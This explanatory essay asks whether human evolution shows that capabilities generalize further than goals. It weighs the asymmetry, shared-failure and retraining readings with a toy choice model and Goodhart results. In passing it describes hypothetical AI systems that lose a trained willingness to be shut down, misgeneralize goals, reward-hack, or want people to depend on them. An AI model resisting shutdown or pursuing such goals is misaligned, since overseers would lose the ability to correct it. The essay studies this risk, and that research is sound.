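# Does human evolution show that capabilities generalize further than goals?

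## The argument from human evolution and the rival explanation

Some writers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, argue from human evolution that capabilities generalize further than goals. They mean that when a system enters conditions unlike those that shaped it, its skills keep working but its goals stop serving their original purpose. Their evidence is that natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet modern humans use contraception. Modern humans have also flown to the Moon, although none of their ancestors had more children because of skill at rocketry. According to a rival explanation, evolved skills fail in new conditions just as evolved drives do, so the human case gives no reason to think that goals generalize less well than capabilities.

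### Natural selection and fitness

Organisms of the same species differ, and some of their heritable differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more descendants become more common. Over thousands of generations this produces eyes and wings that look like an engineer's work, though nobody planned them and nothing in the process looks ahead. Natural selection is an optimizing process only in the sense that, out of many candidates, those that score higher on a certain measure persist. Alignment writers often compare it to training a neural network, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower a measure of error called the loss.

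For natural selection the measure is inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism's genes spread relative to others', through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. A standard result in evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule, gives the condition under which a gene for helping a relative spreads:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one quarter for an aunt and her niece. If a woman has one fewer child but helps her sister have three more, the help passes the test, because half of three is more than one. The same help to a niece fails, because a quarter of three is less than one.

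Fitness is a relative measure. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, points out that its average across a species cannot rise, by definition, so selection can at most bring each individual near a local maximum of its own fitness, with the rest of the species held fixed. Making more DNA does not in itself raise fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the whole argument, observes that an animal could easily copy its genome a few extra times in every cell, but that organisms generally don't. Selection spreads inherited traits through new individuals, so a man who filled a freezer with vials of his own DNA would gain no fitness.

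### Executing adaptations and aiming at fitness

No animal before humans could understand the idea of fitness, let alone use it to plan. Animals instead have proxy drives, which are evolved motives, such as hunger or sexual desire, whose pursuit usually raised fitness in ancestral conditions. A trait's ancestral environment is the range of past conditions in which selection shaped it, so it differs between traits. For example, a fear of heights presumably evolved long before any trait related to speech.

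The taste for sweet food shows how a proxy drive works. In Byrnes's description, a detector on the tongue responds to sugar, and an innate drive in the brain turns that signal into a reward that varies with hunger. The brain's learning system then reinforces whatever behavior led to the reward. Nothing in this process represents children or genes. The drive raised fitness because sweet things in the environment were mostly nourishing and hard to come by. This correlation between what an agent pursues and its fitness in a given environment is called coupling. Because coupling depends on both the agent and the environment, it can collapse even if the agent doesn't change.

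An organism executes adaptations when it does what its evolved drives prompt, whether or not this helps its genes in that instance. An organism aims at fitness when it has some representation of fitness and chooses actions for their expected effect on it. In a stable environment an observer could hardly tell the two apart, since both eat, mate and feed their young, but they behave differently when conditions change. For example, an organism that executes adaptations would go on enjoying a sweetener with no food value, while one that aims at fitness would lose interest on learning what it was. As a harsher test for humans, Byrnes suggests that people who explicitly wanted to maximize fitness would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

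By that test, humans execute adaptations. They can still plan, and a couple may spend years planning to have a child, but they do so because they want a child, not because they want to leave more copies of their genes than other people. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, thinks that people mostly still behave as they always did, though in forms and proportions somewhat outside the old range, and that most still want children. Writers on every side can accept that people do not explicitly aim at fitness, but they disagree about how far behavior has departed from it and what the departure proves.

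### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares give it

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. Several of the items discuss human evolution. He writes that selection optimized human ancestors on an exact and very simple criterion, fitness, but still did not produce minds that pursue it. By his rough chronology, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff without breaking the link between behavior and fitness. He says the link broke later, when many technologies, including contraception, arrived very quickly by the standards of selection. By then, people had also begun to reflect on themselves more, and culture had begun to shape them more.

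According to Yudkowsky, hominids' capabilities generalized far enough to land on the Moon, while their inner goals no longer matched fitness very well. He calls this lesson the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Alignment here is the match between a system's goals and the criterion that shaped it. The clause beginning with "once" limits the claim to minds whose abilities have already become general, so a moth or a turtle whose habits fail in a changed habitat does not directly refute it.

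In *A central AI alignment problem*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022) compares apes with their human descendants. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, because they were incapable of the abstract reasoning that connects a meal to the spread of genes. Humans are capable of it, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons apes did. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace the pleasure of good food with calculations of fitness. Yet humans reached the Moon without natural selection first refining their brains for rocketry over many generations.

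Much of the argument depends on a contrast that Soares draws in a footnote. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not at all eager to replace their likings with an explicit pursuit of fitness, so the same powers of reflection improve their beliefs and leave their likings unchanged. This is an observation from ordinary life, without data, and it needs a qualification because people do tamper with their drives. Byrnes lists the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic, the attention drug Adderall and hormonal birth control. But none of these is meant to bring its user's motives closer to fitness, and Soares's argument requires only that people don't seek that change.

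The argument, with its silent premises filled in, runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, in their ancestral environment.
2. In that environment their behavior served fitness well, through proxy drives and without any idea of fitness.
3. Culture and technology then produced a large distribution shift, that is, a change between the conditions that shaped humans and those in which they now act.
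4. Human skills carried over to the new conditions. People can bring about outcomes, such as a Moon landing, that played no part in shaping them.
5. The pursuit of fitness did not carry over. People follow the old drives where these no longer serve fitness, use condoms, and do not take up fitness as a goal even when they understand it.
6. So in the human case capabilities generalized further than goals.
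7. The cause is a general difference between capabilities and goals, so other systems that come out of an optimizing process, AI systems among them, should show the same pattern.

The asymmetry reading is the view that every step of this argument is correct. On this view, human capabilities carried over to modern conditions but the pursuit of fitness did not, because of a general difference between capabilities and goals. One species cannot establish step 7, the claim about a general cause, so both writers also give theoretical reasons for it. Their main reason is that the world corrects bad reasoning in a way it does not correct goals.

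Steps 4 and 5 also apply different standards. Human skill counts as a success because it achieves what people want, while human motivation counts as a failure because it does not achieve what selection favored. This is appropriate if capability means the ability to bring about whatever outcome one is pursuing, but one could still ask how human skills would fare if they were also judged by fitness.

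Someone who doubts the later steps can still accept a much weaker conclusion. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes that a process that selects things for meeting some criterion may produce things with goals other than meeting it. This conclusion needs only steps 1, 2 and 5. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) seems to rely on roughly this claim. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases it as saying that knowing how selection shaped a mind tells an observer little about what that mind will want elsewhere, and that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. That claim is about how hard it is to predict wants, and the 2022 texts add a comparison between wants and skills.

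### The shared-failure reading

The rival explanation, called the shared-failure reading, starts from the same biology. Selection tuned both human drives and human skills to ancestral conditions, so both should misfire outside them. On this reading, both do, and the human case therefore shows the effects of distribution shift rather than a special weakness of goals.

The sense of pursuit that served hunters on open ground misleads people in spaceflight, much as the taste for sugar leads them to overeat in a sweet shop. A runner who wants to catch someone ahead speeds up. An untrained pilot who tries this with a craft ahead on the same orbit, firing the engine to chase it, climbs into a higher orbit that takes longer to complete and soon drops further behind.

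Those who hold this reading can grant that people do not aim at fitness and that their evolved drives no longer reliably promote it. They deny step 4, that human skills, unlike human drives, carried over. On their account, the Moon landing relied on new knowledge, tools and training rather than on old skills carrying over. Engineers drew on centuries of written and corrected physics, instruments did what eye and hand could not, and the pilots trained for years because their instincts were of little use. Without step 4, the comparison in step 6 has no skills that carried over to set against the drives that didn't, so step 7 has no asymmetry to explain.

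The Moon example mixes immediate transfer with repair, and this dispute requires separating them. Immediate transfer is how well a skill or drive works in new conditions before any further learning or selection. Repair is the later correction of a misfiring skill or drive by individual learning, culture or selection. Comparing rocketry with the taste for ice cream sets a heavily repaired skill against a drive that has had very little repair. A fair comparison would take both at the moment conditions changed, or both after equal efforts at correction.

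A good reply to this is that the ability to repair is itself a human capability, and it carried over. Byrnes reconstructs the case for the asymmetry this way: humans generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them, which worked for seventeenth-century physics and works for twenty-first-century biotechnology. He adds that humans caused the distribution shift themselves. Condoms and ice cream are products of human skill, so a species whose skills had simply failed outside the ancestral environment could never have built the world in which its drives misfire. Yudkowsky likewise takes the Moon landing as a sign that humans have general intelligence rather than a collection of unrelated special-purpose tricks.

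If that is right, step 4 survives in a narrower form: the general ability to learn carried over, but particular skills such as judging a pursuit by eye did not. The shared-failure reading then needs either evidence that drives undergo repair too, or an explanation of why they don't that doesn't rely on goals being weak in general. The asymmetry reading also has a problem, because one person with a general ability to learn could not get to the Moon alone. Some of what looks like the reach of the human mind may be the accumulated work of many people correcting each other's mistakes.

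### The retraining reading

The retraining reading is the view that modern humans learn their skills and values afresh in a new environment, so nothing trained in the old one was carried over. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) stresses that under selection each brain starts learning from scratch, and that what it learns is lost when it dies, except for what culture passes on. If this view is right, a person who grows up with condoms and rockets is a newly trained mind acting in the conditions it was trained in, and neither step 4 nor step 5 describes generalization.

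### Why the question matters for AI

Developers train AI systems in conditions they control and then use them in conditions they don't, so it matters whether goals fail before abilities do. Soares imagines a company that uses games and simulations to train its systems to accept being switched off, and also to correct their mistaken belief that bad situations are unlikely. Then the systems' abilities leap far beyond their training, an event he calls the sharp left turn. The corrected belief survives, but the willingness to be switched off does not. If the asymmetry reading is right, developers should expect this kind of failure, which is the dangerous kind because the system would pursue the wrong goals competently. If skills and goals tend to fail together, a system far outside its training would probably be bad at pursuing its wrong goals, and people would have a better chance of noticing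 in time. On the retraining reading, human history is weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky gives that history great weight because it is the only observed case in which an outer optimizing process produced a general intelligence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues instead that researchers can now directly observe how trained AI systems behave outside their training, and that even poor evidence of this kind is worth more than the analogy.

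## What each explanation predicts

Byrnes notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that women in most countries now have well under the 2.1 or so children each that would keep the population steady. Different failures can produce the same birth rate, so the rate alone doesn't show that human goals failed to carry over. Imagine three childless couples, who all look the same in a birth register. One wants no children and uses contraception, so they are skilled at getting what they want, but what they want no longer serves fitness. Another wants two children but waits too long because both partners misjudge how quickly fertility falls with age. The third wants children and judges the timing correctly but can't find an affordable home, so they lack the opportunity.

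### A model of choice

A small model makes the point exact. It is a constructed example, and its numbers come from no data.

An agent has *n* options to choose from, say *n* kinds of fruit, and it pursues sweetness. It can't measure sweetness directly, so it forms an estimate for each fruit from color or smell and picks the fruit with the highest estimate. Each fruit also has some effect on the agent's fitness, which the agent doesn't consider at all. The outcome depends on three quantities:

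- *c* is the agent's skill, the correlation between its estimates and the true value of what it pursues.
- *r* is the coupling, the correlation between the true value of what it pursues and fitness.
- *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures how far the best-looking of *n* options stands above the average one.

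Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. All the variables follow a joint normal distribution, and the estimate bears on fitness only through the thing pursued. Among equally sweet fruits, then, those that look sweetest are no better or worse for fitness than the rest. It follows that the correlation between the agent's estimate and fitness is *c* × *r*. For normal variables measured in standard deviations, the expected value of one, given another, is their correlation times the value of the other. The chosen option has an estimate of *m*(*n*) on average, so:

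expected attainment = *c* × *m*(*n*)

expected fitness = *c* × *r* × *m*(*n*)

Attainment is how much the agent gets of the thing it pursues. Attainment and fitness are both in standard deviations above the average option, so an agent that picked at random would score zero on both. Fitness here compares the agent's choice with its other options.

For ten options, *m* is 1.54, according to the EnvStats manual page *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*. An approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 3.24 for a thousand options, so a hundredfold increase in options only about doubles *m*.

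| Case | Skill *c* | Coupling *r* | Options *n* | Attainment | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral environment | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Goal failure | 0.80 | 0.30 | 10 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Skill failure | 0.27 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Shortage of options | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Both skill and goal fail | 0.27 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Goal failure with many options | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.78 |

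In the ancestral environment, the agent judges well and the coupling between what it pursues and its fitness is 0.9, which gives it a fitness of 1.11. Fitness drops to 0.37 if coupling falls to 0.3, or if coupling stays at 0.9 and skill falls to 0.27. An agent with its old skill and coupling but only two options does about as badly, so an observer couldn't identify the cause from fitness alone. It helps to measure attainment, which is how much the agent gets of what it pursues. An agent whose coupling has fallen attains as much as its ancestors did, while the unskilled agent attains about a third as much. Dividing fitness by attainment gives the coupling. Poor skill and a shortage of options both lower attainment, though, so attainment alone doesn't show which of them is responsible.

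In the model, the agent also misses the fittest option more often than not, even in the environment that shaped it. Its estimates correlate with fitness at only 0.72 in the ancestral case, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds in simulations that two variables need a correlation of about 0.78 before the top item of ten on one has an even chance of being the top item on the other. That few people compete to donate sperm is therefore poor evidence of weak coupling, though it is good evidence that people don't aim at fitness.

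### How growing power hides weak coupling

Suppose the agent's descendants invent farming, trade and medicine, and their options grow from ten to a thousand. Their fitness rises from 0.37 to 0.78, even though coupling is still 0.3. An observer who measured only fitness might conclude that their motives had partly recovered. The descendants would need roughly 300,000 options to bring fitness back to 1.11 at that coupling.

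Extra options can also hide poor skill. An agent with a skill of 0.38 and a thousand options gets 1.23 of what it pursues, as much as its ancestor got with a skill of 0.8 and ten options. This makes the Moon landing harder to interpret, because humans may have achieved it with good judgment or with mediocre judgment applied to a vast supply of designs, tools and ideas. A defender of the asymmetry reading can reply that humans created that supply, so it counts as capability too. That seems right, and it makes capability in the model *c* × *m*(*n*), not *c* alone. The Moon landing is then evidence about that product, but it doesn't show whether any particular skill survived the change of environment.

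The masking effect also depends on the bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They model the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If goal and discrepancy are normal and independent, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly as selection on the measure gets stricter. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, the correlation among the top options becomes negative and stricter selection does harm. They estimate that in such cases, even with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, and an agent that takes the best of ten options is already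 much stricter than that.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find a similar split. When the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. In an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, stricter selection drives the goal to its minimum.

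Wild fruits probably differ only modestly in sweetness, and even the sweetest feed whoever eats them. A food industry can make a drink that is sweeter than any fruit and has no food value. If modern life contains many such extremes, an agent choosing among a thousand options could end up with lower fitness than it had with ten. Neither paper examines human behavior, so the figure of 0.78 is evidence that power can hide weak coupling, but not that it has done so in humans.

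If coupling turns negative, more power lowers fitness. At an *r* of −0.3, going from ten options to a thousand lowers it from −0.37 to −0.78. An agent that loses all its skill scores zero, the same as picking at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a similar reason for worrying more about goal failures than capability failures in AI systems, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can cause harm only by accident.

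### Telling the failures apart

The essay *2-D Robustness* describes the same ambiguity in trained systems. A system that scores badly on the original measure in new conditions may have broken down, or it may be competently achieving something other than what it was selected for. The essay therefore proposes two scales for how well a system copes with change, one for capabilities and one for alignment, but notes that neither has an obvious measure yet. In the constructed model, *c* and *r* serve as these measures, but only because the model stipulates what the agent pursues.

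An observer of real people has to find that out. A commenter on the essay points out that anyone who assumes people act with perfect skill will infer the wrong goal from clumsy behavior. Such an observer would conclude that the couple who waited too long wanted no children. But the commenter says observers usually have evidence besides the behavior itself, and can also intervene to see what changes. They could ask the couple what they wanted, or tell a similar couple the facts about age and fertility. If the information alone changes what the second couple does, the problem was their knowledge rather than their motives.

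Langosco and colleagues build a comparable check into their definition for trained agents, attributing a low score to a wrong goal only if the agent still acts in a goal-directed way. In tests of agents trained to reach a coin in a video game, they counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end of the level but missed the coin.

### Immediate transfer and repair

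Giving better information to a couple tests whether their mistake can be corrected, not how well their judgment worked before the correction. To compare skills with drives fairly, an observer has to distinguish three moments.

Before anyone has learned about new conditions, performance depends on immediate transfer alone. Repair by learning follows, as individuals notice their mistakes and pick up solutions from one another, and culture preserves what they find. Repair by selection takes many generations. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. At a ratio close to that, learning would finish repairing a skill long before selection had visibly changed a drive.

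*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an artificial agent that fails and then learns to correct the failure. The agent lives in a simple grid world and gets a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While it is clumsy, any improvement in chopping brings more reward. Once it becomes good at chopping, it usually clears the whole world and then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave trees standing when they are scarce. In other runs, trees could not grow back once all were gone, and the agent could never recover. Like humans, this agent changed its environment through its own competence, but it kept learning from the same reward the researchers used to judge it. Humans instead learn from whether they get what they want, and nothing within a lifetime rewards them for fitness as such.

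In the constructed model, an observer who arrives late can mistake a failure of both skills and goals for a failure of goals alone. Suppose a change in the environment cuts skill to 0.27 and coupling to 0.3, each about a third of its ancestral value. At first contact, attainment is 0.42 and fitness is only 0.12. Learning then restores skill to 0.8 but leaves coupling unchanged, so attainment climbs back to 1.23 and fitness rises to 0.37. A pure goal failure produces the same figures. Someone who arrives after the learning finds competent people with misfiring drives and can't tell from this that their skills ever failed.

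In this scenario, skills and goals both fail when people first meet new conditions, as the shared-failure reading says. People then repair their skills but not their goals, so the asymmetry reading correctly describes them afterwards. Whether that still supports the original claim depends partly on what "generalize" means. In nearly all their experiments, Langosco and colleagues measure generalization in the ordinary way, by testing agents in conditions absent from training and allowing no further training. By that standard, a skill that fails and has to be relearned did not generalize. If human skills followed that course, the human case would not show capabilities generalizing further than goals.

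Shah and colleagues use a more generous standard for capabilities than for goals. They call a system capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. A goal is a task that the system already performs well in that setting without tuning. These definitions are provisional and suit their purpose, which is to identify systems that could have done the intended thing but did something else. But because they allow tuning only for capabilities, anyone who applies them to humans has built part of the asymmetry into the terms.

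One substantive claim remains, that learning repairs skills but doesn't change drives. This may be enough for the danger that worries Soares, since a system that quickly relearns its skills and keeps its wrong goals ends up much like one whose skills never failed. But it is a weaker claim, because people have some chance to notice and step in while the skills are failing. The human case also can't show that drives resist correction in general. Selection was the only process pushing them toward fitness, and it had very little time, so the human case shows at most what happens to goals that nobody is correcting.

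### Observations that could separate the readings

How well modern adults get what they want is a weak test. All three readings are consistent with their being good at it, because their skills carried over, because learning repaired those skills, or because they grew up in modern conditions. Their performance on first contact with something new is more informative, but a task can be new to the species without being new to the person, as driving is for most adults who do it. If learning within a lifetime explains everything, the errors of experienced drivers should reflect their own past experience. If selection tuned their sense of speed and distance, some errors should lean toward judgments that would have been right on foot, even in people who have been around cars since childhood.

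The asymmetry and shared-failure readings both predict that people who understand evolutionary theory will still want food, sex and company for their own sake. They differ on whether understanding a faulty intuition corrects it. On the shared-failure reading, skills are as closely tuned to ancestral conditions as drives are, so the intuition should persist. A pilot who has learned orbital mechanics would still feel the urge to speed up toward a craft ahead, much as a nutritionist still likes sugar. On the asymmetry reading, knowledge should correct the pilot's intuition much more readily than the nutritionist's liking for sugar. The retraining reading implies that wants depend on upbringing, so people raised to value large families should want them, whether or not they know any biology.

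Species without cumulative culture (skills and knowledge that build up across generations) are useful evidence because they have little of the repair that makes the human record hard to interpret. Byrnes suggests that other animals mostly misbehave after outside changes, such as a colder climate or a new species, and only occasionally after changes they made themselves. An evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice, can support either side. The cue may now mislead the animal about where to find what it seeks, which is a failure of skill, or the animal may find what it seeks and be harmed by it, which is a failure of coupling. Evidence from these species tests the asymmetry reading least, because Yudkowsky restricts his claim to minds with general abilities.

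If researchers can separate genetic change from cultural change, a genetic trend over generations toward drives that lead to more children in modern conditions would mean that selection is restoring the coupling between drives and reproduction. This wouldn't refute the asymmetry reading, which concerns what happens before selection catches up. The coupling may never recover if conditions keep changing faster than selection can follow.

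| Observation | Asymmetry reading | Shared-failure reading | Retraining reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainment of proxies such as food, sex and comfort | High in new conditions, even where fitness suffers | Poor at first, then high where learning, tools or culture have repaired the skill | High for people who grew up in modern conditions, lower for adults who are new to them |
| First-contact performance of skills | General reasoning works well at once, though narrow habits may fail | Large errors that lean toward what was right in ancestral conditions | Depends on what the person has practiced, however new the task is to the species |
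| Behavior of people who understand fitness | They correct their beliefs readily but don't adopt fitness as a goal | They don't adopt fitness as a goal, and faulty intuitions also persist after they understand them | They pursue many descendants only if their upbringing taught them to want this |
| Species without cumulative culture | No firm prediction, because the claim covers only minds with general capabilities | Drives and skills both misfire, with no consistent advantage for skills | Animals that learn more in a lifetime adjust better, both in what they seek and in how they get it |
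| Change over generations | Attainment grows with technology, and weak coupling persists until selection catches up | Learning and culture repair skills quickly, while selection repairs drives slowly if conditions hold still | Skills and values shift with upbringing, within a generation or two and without genetic change |

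## Arguments that skills survive change better than goals

If learning repairs skills but leaves drives alone, whether other minds would show the same pattern depends on why this happens. A review of Soares's 2022 essay, *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, stresses that he describes a mechanism that would make capabilities generalize more, in addition to observing that they have done so thus far. Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe related mechanisms, while Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that the asymmetry runs the other way.

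### How the world corrects beliefs

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is roughly one right answer to the questions of what the environment is like, how to learn about it, and what one's actions will do. A false belief leads to false predictions, and when those predictions fail, they show where the belief needs changing. A bad way of forming beliefs leads to false predictions about many things at once, so almost any process that rewards success will tend to improve it. There is no single right goal, because many different goals are consistent and stable when their owner reflects on them, and no fact about the world contradicts them.

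Selection works only on differences in reproduction, so as long as the sweetest foods within reach are also the most nourishing, it can't favor a craving for nourishment over a craving for sweetness. A goal can therefore match the selection criterion in past cases but not in new ones, and selection will have had no chance to correct it.

But false beliefs can fit past cases too. A sailor who thinks the stars are lamps fixed to a dome can steer by them all his life without being surprised. When a belief fails in a new case, the person relying on it doesn't get the result they expected, and so has a reason to change the belief. A person who enjoys a diet drink gets what they wanted, and so has no such reason to change the goal. The argument therefore works best as a claim about new conditions, which give a mind error signals about its beliefs but not about its goals.

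Even beliefs get corrected only if something tests them, and the correction may come too late. The couple who misjudged how fast fertility falls will learn the truth when they can no longer use it. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy get little hard feedback and have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Byrnes sees a kernel of truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. One of his commenters adds religion, where the best predictor of a person's faith is the one they were born into. Beliefs that the world doesn't test seem to drift much as goals do. The beliefs behind the Moon landing are among the most heavily tested that people have, so the landing is a poor guide to how beliefs usually fare.

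### Good reasoning serves any objective

Soares compares good reasoning to a well that a system slides into from many directions. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as countless facts about sharing apples rest on the laws of arithmetic. A hunter tracking a deer and a trader judging a stranger's honesty both do better if they notice evidence against their first guess. But good reasoning can serve different goals, and Soares argues that nothing similar pulls a system's goal toward the one its trainer intended.

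The standard formula of decision theory makes the free parameter visible:

value of an action = sum over all outcomes of *p*(outcome, given the action) × *u*(outcome)

Here *p* is the probability the agent gives to an outcome and *u* is how much the agent wants it. An agent that ignores evidence about *p* will keep being surprised, but no amount of evidence about what will happen determines *u*. Whatever *u* is, free information never lowers the value such an agent can expect, as measured by *u*. People who want money, converts or many children all gain from the same improvement in *p*. Almost any task can therefore create pressure toward good reasoning, while pressure toward one particular *u* needs a specific source.

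Humans fit the formula only loosely, and Soares himself grants that they aren't very lawful reasoners in an absolute sense. The larger difficulty is that evolved drives don't separate cleanly into *p* and *u*. Fear of snakes contains both a wish to get away and something like a guess that snakes are dangerous. If a man still flinches at snakes in a country without venomous ones, it isn't obvious whether his goal or his belief has misfired. The taste for sugar can likewise count as a goal or as an outdated guess about which foods nourish. A defender of the shared-failure reading could therefore describe many supposed failures of human goals as failures of evolved knowledge. The best reply is that these drives don't update as beliefs do. The man can learn all about the local snakes and still flinch, and people who know what a diet drink is still enjoy it.

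Soares also expects good reasoning to undermine whatever good behavior a system had before. A system can reach almost any objective more easily if it stays switched on, so one that learned to accept shutdown as a habit will find, once it reasons well, that the habit gets in its way. In humans, the same logic partly favors fitness. People can achieve almost any aim more easily if they are alive, healthy and well supplied with food and allies, all of which helped ancestral humans reproduce. But having children takes time and money that other aims need. If Soares is right, people who gain new capabilities should become very good at staying alive and much less reliable at reproducing. Long lives and small families fit this prediction, but better medicine and expensive housing could produce the same pattern even if people's goals had not changed.

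### Accumulating ideas and a self-made shift

Byrnes attributes the growth of human skill to three steps: people generate ideas, select the ones that work or make sense, and accumulate them without limit, each building on earlier successes. Natural selection does the same with genetic variants, but it can select only on outside evidence. People can use outside evidence, such as a failed experiment or a company's bankruptcy, but they can also use what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits what they already know. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data.

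In Byrnes's reconstruction of the argument, skills generalize further than goals because learners in any orderly universe can check whether their plans succeed and their ideas are consistent, but have no comparable way to check whether outcomes are good. This learning process also produced the new conditions humans live in, so humans created their own distribution shift.

An imposed change, such as a colder climate, arrives regardless of what an animal wants or can do, so it may upset both skills and drives. When people change their own environment, they make changes they are able to make, usually in small steps, and the relevant skills have to work at each step or the change doesn't happen. This guarantees that skills look good in self-made environments. That selection effect weakens the evidence that skills survive change better than goals, because nobody sees the environments that people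 tried to build and couldn't.

Self-made change also differs in direction. A change in climate is as likely to affect one drive as another, but people build things that satisfy their drives. Byrnes observes that ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more strongly and directly than what came before. He compares this to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. People thus keep creating options that satisfy their drives extremely well, with no matching gain in fitness. Byrnes excepts social drives such as friendship and love, which he thinks current technology can't exploit very effectively, though the spread of AI companions worries him. If he is right, the coupling between drives and fitness should have weakened more for drives that a product can satisfy than for those that still require other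 people.

Even when humans change their own environment, the change is imposed on most of them. The designers of a slot machine understand how it works, but the player faces it unprepared. The machine makes money from both the player's poor sense of odds and his pleasure in winning, so an environment built with human skill can exploit flaws in other people's skills as well as their drives. Such changes show that some people's abilities worked in new conditions, but not how well everyone else's did.

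### How fast selection corrects goals

Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" against false beliefs but not against goals that fit only a particular range of test cases. He is right by definition while conditions stay within that range, since goals that lead to the same behavior result in the same number of descendants. Once conditions change, the goals lead to different behavior, and people whose drives lead them to have fewer surviving children pass on fewer copies of the genes behind those drives. Selection therefore does correct goals that reduce fitness, and the important question is how quickly it does so.

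A simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose a genetic variant strengthens the wish for children, and its carriers leave 1 + *s* times as many descendants per generation as everyone else. Ignoring chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, the odds that a person carries it grow as follows:

odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The table shows how long such a variant would take to spread from 1 percent of the population to half of it, assuming 25 years per generation. The advantages are invented for illustration.

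| Advantage *s* | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 462 | about 11,500 |
| 10 percent | 48 | about 1,200 |
| 50 percent | 11 | about 280 |

Even a large advantage of 10 percent would raise the variant's frequency only from 1 percent to 1.3 percent in three generations. A drive that depends on many genes can begin to shift sooner, because much of the relevant variation is already common, but a large change would still take many generations.

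People can correct a belief when a prediction fails, but selection corrects goals only over generations, as descendants of people with one set of drives replace people with another. This works only if the same drives keep raising fitness for long enough. They might if the climate turned permanently colder. But when people keep changing their own environment, a drive that raises fitness in one century may not do so in the next.

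An AI system whose training ends before people use it doesn't get even this slow correction. But if its developers keep training it and can recognize what went wrong, they can respond within days.

### First contact or later correction

Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects errors in people's beliefs, but it can do so only after someone has made them. His argument therefore allows human skills to fail badly at first in new conditions. He and Soares make a stronger claim about methods, which is that if many tasks have already improved a mind's general way of forming beliefs, that method should work from the start on an unfamiliar task, even while particular judgments go wrong.

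*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives two main reasons for the asymmetry. One is that general ability helps with almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment tends to teach it, whereas developers have to design training very precisely to instill the values they intend. This argument resembles Soares's attractor argument, and it applies before a system meets new conditions.

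The other reason is that capable systems correct their own skills but not their goals. Suppose an AI model has learned from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. The model applies the rule while simulating a bridge in a storm. When the simulation goes wrong, the model traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates it without the rule. Suppose flawed training has also left the model wanting people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but whether it tries to remove the desire depends on what else it wants, because no failed simulation shows that the desire is mistaken.

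The essay finds the same contrast in people. A surge of adrenaline that once helped people face a tiger now hinders a student during a math test. The student knows this and tries to avoid the thoughts that trigger it. Condoms have made sexual desire less effective at leading to reproduction, but people feel no urge to correct that.

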